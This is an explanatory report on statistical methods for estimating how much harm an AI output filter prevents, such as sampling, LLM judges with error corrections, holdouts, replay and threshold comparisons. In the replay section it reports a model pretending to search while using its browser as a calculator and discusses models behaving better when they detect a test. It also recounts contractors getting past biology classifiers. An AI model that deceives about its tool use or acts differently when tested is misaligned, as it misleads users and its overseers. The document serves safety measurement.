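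One assumption is that attackers send this assistant the same requests in the same order and only spend longer on them, which leaves out attackers who switch to another model. If an equally capable model without safeguards were available, most attackers would use it, and the true number of attacks prevented could be close to zero while the formula still gave 0.48.

Clymer and colleagues call their method a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. The method suits projects that take weeks and many requests. They acknowledge that a case based on it is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. It therefore doesn't suit the self-harm example, where one answer may be enough and a retry takes seconds.

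## How is the harm prevented estimated from flagged answers?

An operator can estimate how many fewer harmful answers reached users, though it can't observe what users would have done with the blocked ones. To make the estimate, it has judges read three random samples: flagged drafts, the replacements users got instead, and answers the filter let through.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a service writes 1,000,000 drafts in a month and its filter flags 2,000 of them. For now, assume that the judges make no mistakes and that users would have sent the same requests without the filter.

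The judges read 400 of the 2,000 flagged drafts and find 120 harmful, or 30%. Another 400 would have given a slightly different share, so the result needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Here the interval is about 26% to 35%. If 30% of all 2,000 flagged drafts are harmful, the filter intercepted 600 harmful drafts.

The judges then read the 400 replacements that users received for those drafts and find 8 harmful. That is 2%, or about 40 of the 2,000 replacements, so the filter prevented a net total of about 600 − 40 = 560 harmful answers.

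Finally, they read 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged answers and find 2 harmful ones, which suggests that about 200 harmful answers went unflagged in the whole month. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, its interval is wide, from about 24 to 721.

| Harmful answers delivered | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| From the 2,000 flagged drafts | 600 | 40 |
| From the 998,000 unflagged drafts | 200 | 200 |
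| Total | 800 | 240 |

The filter reduced harmful answers by 560 out of 800, or 70%. The next table shows how much that figure changes when one of the three estimates moves to either end of its interval and the other two stay the same.

| Estimate | Interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts intercepted | 514 to 693 | 66% to 73% |
| Harmful replacements | 17 to 78 | 73% to 65% |
| Misses | 24 to 721 | 90% to 42% |

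Nearly all the uncertainty comes from harmful answers that weren't flagged, even though the judges spent more than 90% of their reading on unflagged answers. Reading more flagged drafts would hardly reduce it.

### Why flagged drafts can't give a percentage

Let F be the number of flags and U the number of unflagged answers. Let a be the harmful share of flagged drafts, b the harmful share of replacements, and m the harmful share of unflagged answers. Then

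harmful answers without the filter = Fa + Um

harmful answers with the filter = Fb + Um

harmful answers prevented = F(a − b)

reduction = F(a − b) / (Fa + Um)

Users receive the harmful answers the filter misses whether or not it is used, so Um cancels when the operator subtracts one total from the other. The operator can therefore estimate the 560 without reading any unflagged answers. But Um stays in the denominator of the percentage reduction. If the filter had missed 10,000 harmful answers instead of 200, the judges would have found the same things among the flagged drafts and replacements, yet the reduction would have been 5%.

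Recall has the same problem. It is Fa / (Fa + Um), which here is 600 out of 800, or 75%. Across the interval for the misses alone, it ranges from 45% to 96%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) discuss this problem for social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the term. To show what can go wrong, they built a crude keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled, about 100,000 of them as toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which 58% were toxic. It classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, which is accuracy in the literal sense, but it removed only 33% of the toxic ones (its recall).

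Literal accuracy is even less useful for the invented service. Its filter makes 1,600 mistakes by flagging 1,400 harmless drafts and missing 200 harmful ones, so it is 99.84% accurate. A filter that never flagged anything would miss all 800 harmful drafts but make no other mistakes, so it would be 99.92% accurate.

Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead. Precision is statistically simple to estimate, because a random sample of removed posts is enough. Estimating recall requires looking for violations among everything the platform left up.

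### How many answers must judges read?

When harm is rare, reviewers must read many unflagged answers. Wei and colleagues wanted to estimate the share of toxic comments among those that got past the filter, to within 20% of its true value. Since that share was 4.1%, a random sample of about 2,200 comments would be enough. In the invented service, the share is 0.02%, and the same precision would require reading over 300,000 of the 998,000 unflagged answers.

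The judges often find no misses. If a share m of the answers is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all harmless is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so after finding no misses in n answers, the operator can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 3/n (the "rule of three"). If the judges had found no misses in their 10,000 answers, there could still have been up to about 300 in the month. The operator could then have claimed a reduction of at least 62%.

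Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, where the limit can be worryingly high. If 500 of the 10,000 answers were in Spanish and none was harmful, the limit for Spanish answers would be 0.6%, twenty times the overall limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says readers should also ask how thorough the search for harm was. Judges who can't recognise a recipe written in code will find no misses of that kind, however many answers they read.

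*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tries to get round the problem. It notes that 2,000 test answers per model typically contain no failures, which doesn't establish how rare failures are. It proposes making failures more common artificially, measuring how often they occur, and using the result to estimate the rate under normal conditions. The method estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, so an operator would still need to know how often users send similar prompts.

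### Looking where misses are likely

Judges can find more of the missed harmful answers with the same number of readings if they don't choose answers uniformly. Suppose a second classifier scores all 998,000 unflagged answers and gives 1,200 of them a high score. The judges read all 1,200 and find 180 harmful. They use their remaining 8,800 readings on a random sample of the other 996,800 answers and find no harmful ones.

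The 180 can't simply be divided by 10,000, because the judges deliberately read the most suspicious answers. Each harmful answer must count for as many answers as it represents. If πᵢ is the probability that answer i was chosen for reading, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, then

estimated misses = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over the answers read

The estimate uses inverse-probability weighting. The judges read every high-scoring answer, so each of the 180 counts once. They read only one in 113 of the others, so a harmful answer among those would have counted 113 times.

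The estimate is therefore 180 misses. By the rule of three, the low-scoring answers could contain up to 340 more, for a total of 520. With 180 and 520 misses as the limits, the filter's reduction lies between 50% and 72%, compared with 42% to 90% for the uniform sample of the same size.

Suppose the true number of misses is 200, with 20 of them among the low-scoring answers. The method is unbiased, so its estimates would average 200 over many repetitions. But about five samples in six would contain none of the 20 and give an estimate of 180. The rest would usually contain one and give 293. An operator who published only the estimate of 180 would be ignoring the low-scoring answers, which may well include those a successful attacker obtained.

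Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate what share of the views on its site goes to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every post's chance above zero, which is essential because weighting cannot correct for posts that had no chance of selection. Across three policy areas, samples selected by both views and risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone.

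The score only determines which answers get read, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became 63% wider.

Relying too heavily on the risk score can also widen the interval. In the same simulation, multiplying views by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, and using the square of the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. With the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated every estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses this problem by estimating how good the scores are and mixing score-based sampling with uniform sampling accordingly.

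### When the judge is a model

Paying people to read 10,000 answers is expensive, so operators often have a language model do it. Recall and specificity describe how accurate the model is. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful answers it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers it labels harmless.

Suppose the judge has a specificity of 99.9%. Of the 10,000 unflagged answers, 9,998 are harmless, and the judge wrongly labels about 10 of them harmful. Even if it also catches both real misses, about 10 of the 12 answers it labels harmful are false positives. Scaled up, this gives an estimate of about 1,200 misses instead of 200, and the filter's estimated reduction falls from 70% to 31%.

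Epidemiologists have long known how to correct for this, because medical tests make the same kinds of mistakes. Let h be the share of answers the judge calls harmful, θ the share that really is harmful, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge's hits consist of real and false ones:

h = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

θ = (h + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

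In the example, h is 0.0012, c is 0.999 and s is 1, so θ comes out at 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) brought this correction to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. People label a calibration set, which the judge labels too, and the comparison provides estimates of s and c. These estimates are uncertain themselves, so the interval has to include their error. If the judge labels n answers, and the calibration set has m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

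[h(1 − h)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to 1, so the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how precisely the operator knows the judge's specificity. If the operator believed the specificity was 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the same 12 hits would give an estimate of 700 misses, and if it believed 99.88%, they would give an estimate of zero.

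People would have to label several hundred thousand harmless answers to measure the judge's specificity precisely enough to estimate the 200 misses to within 50%. They could get the same precision without the judge by reading fewer than 80,000 unflagged answers. When misses are very rare, the correction is right in theory but takes more human labour than it saves.

The formula can also give negative estimates, which are impossible. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020), a letter about COVID-19 surveys, warns that this happens often. In the example, the estimate is negative whenever the judge produces fewer than 10 hits, which would happen by chance alone about one time in four.

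At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only when the judge's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the rate it measures, or when its disagreement with human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system can reliably detect. They put more effort into keeping false positives down, and when the measured rate jumps, experts check the most influential hits before the change is accepted as real. Checking hits is also a good idea for a filter's operator. A person can read twelve answers in a few minutes, and removing the ten false ones corrects most of the error. The main thing left to estimate is then the number of harmful answers the judge missed.

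An operator may need only to show that misses are below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true harmful share into a limit on the judge's hits:

limit on hits = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × limit on harm

With a limit of 0.05%, a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge's hits must be reliably below 14.5 per 10,000 answers. Since 10 of those would be false hits anyway, it is hard to distinguish a safe filter from an unsafe one.

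### Can one calibration set serve for everything?

The correction takes the least work if people calibrate the judge once and reuse the result. Lee and colleagues show that reusing it is valid even when the share of harmful answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

A judge's error rates on flagged drafts and their replacements often differ from its error rates on ordinary answers. Harmless drafts that a filter has flagged tend to look harmful, so the judge will probably mislabel them as harmful more often than it does ordinary harmless answers. If a fallback model writes the replacements, the judge may also be more or less accurate on them because their style differs from the main model's.

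Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's quality can depend on which model's answers it judges. Fiedler scored judges by s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when judging one small model's biology answers and only 0.18 when judging another's. In one comparison of the two models, a correction that used the same calibration for both favoured the worse model with high apparent confidence.

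Comparing drafts with replacements is this kind of comparison, so the operator should have people label some drafts, some replacements, and some unflagged answers. Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's quality differs between the groups before trusting any corrected result.

### Many model labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses a judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. People label a small random sample, and the judge labels both that sample and everything else. The estimate is

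judge's share on the large set + (human share − judge's share) on the small set

Suppose people label 200 of the 2,000 flagged drafts and find 31% harmful, while the judge labels 50% of the same drafts harmful, an overcount of 19 percentage points. If the judge labels 48% of the other 1,800 harmful, the PPI estimate is 48 − 19 = 29%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method and compared it with using a model's labels without correction. In every application the paper presents, the confidence interval from uncorrected labels missed the true value.

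Plain PPI has a weakness, which *PPI++* (2023) set out to fix: with a poor judge, it can be less precise than the human labels alone. The improved version multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ:

human share + λ × (judge's share on the large set − judge's share on the small set)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI. In the example, λ = 0.45 gives 31 + 0.45 × (48 − 50) = 30.1%. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, so the operator can choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval.

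*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods and proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. The paper's formulas give the following margins of error for the flagged drafts, assuming that 30% are harmful, people label 200 and the judge labels all 2,000.

| Method | Judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity | Judge with 95% of each |
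|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.4 | ±4.1 |
| PPI | ±6.7 | ±3.8 |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 | ±3.5 |

With the better judge, PPI++ makes 200 human labels as informative as about 675. With the weaker judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction is much worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues still prefer that correction because PPI can become biased when the human-labelled sample has a different mix of answers from the rest. An operator can avoid this problem by drawing the sample at random from the same drafts, so PPI++ is normally the better choice.

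The gains largely disappear for unflagged answers. Suppose people label 10,000 of them, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity labels the rest. Plain PPI would more than double the margin of error, because the judge's false positives would outnumber its true positives. PPI++ would make the 10,000 human labels about as informative as 11,600. If the judge produced only one false positive per 100,000 harmless answers, they would be as informative as roughly 64,000. So the judge helps a lot only if its false-positive rate is well below the share of unflagged answers that are harmful.

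Operators can also combine PPI with unequal sampling. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) has people label mostly the answers on which the model is unsure. The estimate starts with the judge's labels for all N answers, and adds a weighted correction for each one that a person has read:

(1/N) × [sum of all the judge's labels + sum of (human label − judge's label) / πᵢ over the answers people read]

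If every answer has the same chance of being read, this is ordinary PPI. If answers are less likely to be read when the judge is confident, a confidently wrong judge makes the estimate noisy, because people rarely read the answers it gets wrong, and each one they do read has a large weight.

### Giving severe harm more weight

So far, every harmful answer has counted the same, whether it contained an insult or instructions for making a nerve agent. An operator can instead give each answer a severity weight wᵢ, so the total becomes the sum of wᵢyᵢ / πᵢ. Dobi and colleagues similarly weight posts by views, so a rule-breaking post seen a million times counts for more than one that nobody saw.

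Suppose the operator gives minor harm a weight of 1, serious harm 10 and extreme harm 1,000. Of the 120 harmful drafts in the flagged sample, 100 are minor, 18 serious and 2 extreme. The harmful replacements and both misses are minor.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged drafts | 500 × 1 + 90 × 10 + 10 × 1,000 = 11,400 | 40 |
| Misses | 200 | 200 |
| Weighted total | 11,600 | 240 |

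By the weighted estimate, the filter appears to have prevented 98% of the harm. But if one of the two misses in the sample of 10,000 answers had been extreme, it would have represented about 100 extreme misses in the whole month, and the estimated reduction would have been 10%.

Even if the sample contains no extreme misses, by the rule of three there could still be up to 300 in the month. Publishing the 98% figure without that limit would be misleading. A separate estimate for each level of severity is more informative, because it shows that the operator has good evidence about minor harm and very little about extreme harm. For the extreme category, the only practical approach is to look where misses are likely, and adversarial testing may provide better evidence than any sample of ordinary traffic.

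Severity weights also change which answers judges should read. If a classifier can identify answers on subjects where extreme harm is possible, such as toxicology, the operator can sample those answers heavily even if most of them are harmless.

### Many attempts by one user

One person can cause dozens of flags by rewording the same request, so 2,000 flags may come from far fewer than 2,000 people. Rates also depend on whether users or messages are counted. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did.

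Repeated attempts by the same people don't invalidate the worked estimate, as long as the judges sample drafts individually and at random. The interval of 26% to 35% then holds for that month's 2,000 flags, no matter how few people caused them.

It fails if the judges choose users at random and read all their flagged drafts, which is tempting because the context makes each draft easier to judge. Drafts from the same user tend to be alike, so the fourth tells the judges less than the first. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

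effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of drafts per user, and ρ measures how similar the verdicts on one user's drafts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 400 drafts came from 100 users with four each, and ρ were 0.5, they would give as much precision as 160 independent drafts. The margin of error would grow from about 4.5 percentage points to 7.

The interval also fails as a forecast, because one attacker can change the results substantially and the number of such attackers may vary from month to month. Suppose one attacker caused 300 of the 2,000 flags, and 290 of those drafts were harmful. Without that person, the filter would have intercepted 310 harmful drafts instead of 600, and its precision would have been 18%.

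A bootstrap is one way to include this uncertainty. The operator draws users at random from its own data, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as it started with. It keeps all of each user's sampled answers, recalculates the estimate, and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The attacker is absent from about 37% of these draws and appears twice or more in others, which makes the interval suitably wide. Fiedler's general rule is that the unit drawn should match the design of the evaluation. The draws contain only answers from the original sample, so if the judges found no misses, every draw will contain none, and the operator still needs the rule of three.

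Retries also affect the estimate. In the earlier self-harm example, suppose 200 of the 600 intercepted drafts were responses to retries that users would not have sent if they had received the first answer. Without the filter, users would then have received 400 + 200 = 600 harmful answers instead of 800. With the filter, they still received 240, so it prevented 360, a reduction of 60% instead of 70%.

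The operator can roughly estimate the size of this effect by counting only the first flagged draft from each user on each subject. This method removes too many drafts if some users would have asked again anyway, and too few if some retried from a second account.

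## Can the world without the filter be observed?

The worked estimate assumed that users would have sent the same requests with the filter off. To check that, an operator has to look at unfiltered answers or find a close substitute. Some methods deliberately let harmful answers through, which may be reasonable if the answers contain swear words but reckless if they help someone make nerve agents.

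### Shadow mode before launch

A filter in shadow mode blocks nothing, so judges can read complete drafts instead of fragments, and the operator sees what each user asks next. In the earlier example with 200 retries, judges would find about 400 harmful drafts instead of 600, because users would have no block to get around.

The operator has to assume that traffic will stay the same once the filter starts blocking. This assumption is doubtful for attackers, who have no reason to disguise their requests while nothing blocks them. A filter that flags 90% of harmful drafts in shadow mode may catch a smaller share after launch.

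With the filter from the worked estimate, users would receive about 560 more harmful answers during a month in shadow mode than during a month of blocking. If the service had no filter before, shadow mode only delays the protection. A delay of a few weeks is acceptable for insults, but not for weapons instructions. For those, a developer can run the new filter in shadow mode behind an old one that still blocks. Users lose no protection, and the developer learns which drafts only the new filter would stop, but not what users would have done with the drafts that the old filter withheld.

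### Leaving some users unfiltered at random

In a randomised holdout, the operator switches the filter off for a small, randomly chosen share of users. Because the choice is random, any difference in later behaviour between these users and the rest, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the filter. The operator has to randomise by user rather than by request, because otherwise a blocked user could resend the same request until one attempt went unfiltered.

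A holdout is a poor tool for counting harmful answers. In the worked estimate, a holdout of 1% of users would produce about 10,000 drafts a month, of which 8 would be harmful on average. Chance alone could move that count anywhere from 3 to 14, and judges would have to read all 10,000 drafts to find the harmful ones. Reading 400 blocked drafts gave a better estimate of what the filter intercepted. But a holdout can show what happens after the first answer, including whether people get hurt, if the operator has some way to find out.

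A trial that withholds the filter from some users exposes them to harm it could have prevented. In the invented trial from earlier, 5 in 1,000 users were harmed without a filter and 3 in 1,000 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the operator would need about 15,600 users in each group. About 31 more people in the unfiltered group would be harmed than if the filter had covered them.

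Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, raise the further objection that malicious users could exploit the randomisation in such experiments on social media. Someone who opens 100 accounts on a service with a 1% holdout has a 63% chance of getting at least one without a filter.

For the most severe harms, the operator would also learn almost nothing from a holdout. If 10 of a service's 10 million users wanted to build a biological weapon, a 1% holdout would most likely include none of them. If it did include one, the operator would have given that person an unfiltered model.

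Holdouts, which leave a random share of traffic unfiltered, are defensible for mild harms such as profanity. For self-harm, an operator can run experiments that keep everyone's current protection in place. It could send a curt refusal to a random half of blocked users and a sympathetic message to the rest. It could also give a random group a stricter filter to measure how much harm the extra strictness prevents.

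### Eleven months without a biology filter

Anthropic once accidentally ran something close to a holdout for its bioweapon filters, which it disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. The fullest account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic uses outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. It first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biology in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms these workers used. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of the classifiers' verdicts, so anyone looking for suspicious exchanges later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

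The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have been hired by one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make the model misbehave.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message the workers had sent, looking for harmful biology. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

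Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi doubts this because an attacker may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, and a single exchange could supply one. Anthropic was less reassured about its controls, writing that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web. It also raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

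The review is fairly good evidence that these contractors didn't use Claude to plan an attack. It is much weaker evidence of what the filter prevents among the public, because the contractors were hired to talk to the model and presumably expected somebody to read the result. An attacker looking for an unguarded model could not have known that this one existed. In a separate incident, however, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological classifiers for about two weeks.

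Even if the contractors had been a random sample of the public, 50,000 people would be too few. Finding no attacker among them is compatible, by the rule of three, with up to 60 attackers per million users, or 600 on a service with 10 million. If the true rate were one per million, a group of 50,000 would contain no attacker about 95% of the time, with or without a filter.

These limits also assume that the scan missed nothing. If it caught only half of all serious misuse, the upper limit would double to 120 per million. Anthropic could estimate Sonnet 5's recall from the red-teaming exercises, because it knows which transcripts came from people deliberately asking for harmful biology. The estimate would be the share of those transcripts that Sonnet 5 marked, though attackers who hide their purpose would be harder to catch than testers who don't.

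The scan also covered only what the workers wrote, so it could overlook a harmful answer from Claude to an innocent-looking question. And it seems to have marked far less than a blocking filter would. At the refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++, one exchange in 2,000, a filter would have stopped about 66,500 of the 133 million exchanges, many of them wrongly. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and the contractors may have discussed biology less than customers do. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many answers the filter is meant to stop would not have counted as high risk in the scan.

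Whether the filter would have prevented any harm also depends on whether harm is counted in harmful answers or in attacks. The filter would probably have blocked some of the answers the red-teamers got, but it apparently would not have prevented any attacks.

WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. One request was for help making a virus more harmful.

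Anthropic could still learn more from the accident. Because nothing blocked the answers, the transcripts contain them in full. The company could run its blocking classifiers over the transcripts now and have judges read a sample of the flagged answers, which would give it the results of an eleven-month test in shadow mode. Those results would show how many harmful answers the filter would have intercepted in this group, though not among the public.

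### Replaying past requests offline

An operator can also create unfiltered answers that no user receives. It takes requests from its records, sends them to the main model again with the filter off, and has judges read the answers. This is especially useful when the filter blocked a request before the model wrote anything. If the model answers such a request 20 times and 6 of the answers are harmful, the user would have had roughly a 30% chance of getting a harmful one.

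OpenAI has tested how well replay predicts real behaviour, though its aim was to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model and removed details that could identify the user. They kept each conversation up to a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about using a tool. After release, the same judge examined live conversations so the team could compare the forecast with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

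The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly close. Their median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

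Williams and colleagues compared their method, replay, with two simpler ones. The first was OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the live rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests predicted the direction correctly 7 times and replay 12 times. The second method assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, and it worked about as well overall as replay. Replay was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the live results, but after the model's release, and used a version of replay it had updated in the meantime.

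An error of a factor of 1.5 makes a considerable difference to the estimated benefit of a filter. Suppose a replay gives an estimate of 800 harmful answers without the filter, and users received 240 with it. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true number without the filter is between 533 and 1,200, and the filter reduced harmful answers by between 55% and 80%. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 21, the true number could be as low as 38, in which case users received more harmful answers with the filter than they would have without it.

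Forecasts can be wrong because people ask a new model different things or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the live service. To separate these causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors came from the replay conditions, and without them the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is a problem for anyone evaluating a filter, because they replay the current model on current requests and so face mainly errors from the replay conditions. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live service, which it has since corrected. A filter's operator can look for such errors by replaying some requests that were not blocked and comparing the new answers with the ones users received.

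A replay could also give misleading results if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. This doesn't seem to have happened much. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of live ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world. Replaying a blocked hacking request to an agent with working tools might lead it to attack a real company. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. Another model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

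Replay is the most defensible design for severe harms, since no user gets a harmful answer from it. The operator has to store users' conversations, though, and securely keep any dangerous answers it generates. Replaying ordinary traffic also works poorly for rare events. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. An operator studying a filter can partly avoid this problem by replaying only the blocked requests, where most of the harm should be.

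A replay can't show how the user would have reacted to the new answer. The operator can replay only each user's first blocked request on a subject to leave out most retries.

Outsiders can also try replay with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. However, WildChat doesn't record which requests a company's filter blocked, so outsiders can use it to estimate how a model behaves but not what a particular filter stopped.

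### Before and after a change

Whenever a developer changes a filter, it can compare the harmful answers users received before and after. This takes little effort, but it works only if nothing else changed at the same time, and usually a lot does. In OpenAI's data, the rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation may have come from updates to the models' instructions. Ordinary drift could easily hide a filter change's modest effect or be mistaken for one.

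A comparison group helps show how much of a rise in harmful answers came from a filter change. Suppose a developer loosens its biology filter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in August 2026, and harmful biology answers rise from 50 a month to 80. Over the same period, harmful chemistry answers rise from 40 to 60, although the chemistry filter stayed the same. If harmful biology answers would also have risen by 50% without the change, they would have reached 75, so the change accounts for only 5 of the 30 extra answers. The developer has to assume that harmful answers in the two subjects would have grown at the same rate, which is more credible if they did so in earlier months.

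Loosening a filter just to measure the effect is equivalent to a holdout that includes every user, so it is acceptable only for mild harms. If the developer already has good reasons to change the filter, measuring the result adds no danger. For the most severe harms, there will usually be no known cases before or after the change, so comparing the two periods can't show whether the change was safe.

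### Just above and just below the threshold

A filter with a threshold treats nearly identical texts differently. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this to study Facebook, where a classifier scores comments from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. It deletes comments that score above a second, higher threshold and warns whoever wrote them. Comments just below and just above the second threshold are similar, so any sudden difference in what happens next is probably due to the deletion.

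The method is called regression discontinuity. Here it had to allow for exceptions, because Facebook also deletes some lower-scoring comments after users report them, and other systems spare some higher-scoring ones. The researchers corrected for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold / jump in the share of comments deleted there

For example, if the share of comments deleted rose by 50 percentage points at the threshold and later violations fell by 0.06 per person, a deletion would reduce later violations by 0.12.

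The team analysed 412 million comments by adult Facebook users in the United States from June to August 2022. It counted how many comments people posted later and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted.

| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders: comments hidden or deleted in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| First-time offenders: comments and posts in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
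| Short threads: later comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Short threads: later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |

The effect on rule-breaking lasted. After 28 days, first-time offenders had 0.19 fewer comments hidden or deleted, but the drop in how much they posted was no longer clear. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants also broke the rules less after a deletion. Deletions had no clear effect on other participants in longer threads, and neither did hiding a comment.

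The study measured rule-breaking using Facebook's own moderation. If people learned to word their threats so that the classifier missed them, the count would fall even though the threats continued. But the study may also understate the effect, because Facebook already hides most comments just below the deletion threshold, so deleting is being compared with hiding rather than with doing nothing.

The method carries over to chatbots better than the results do. When Facebook deletes a comment, it warns the person who wrote it and spares other people from reading it. A chatbot's filter blocks text that the model wrote, in a conversation with no bystanders, and the user may ask again, as many users in Kireyev's study did after a refusal. Deleting a comment roughly halved later violations on Facebook, but that doesn't show that blocking a draft would halve a user's later attempts. An operator could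 use the same design to measure the effect by comparing what users do after a draft that scored 0.51 and was blocked with what they do after one that scored 0.49 and got through.

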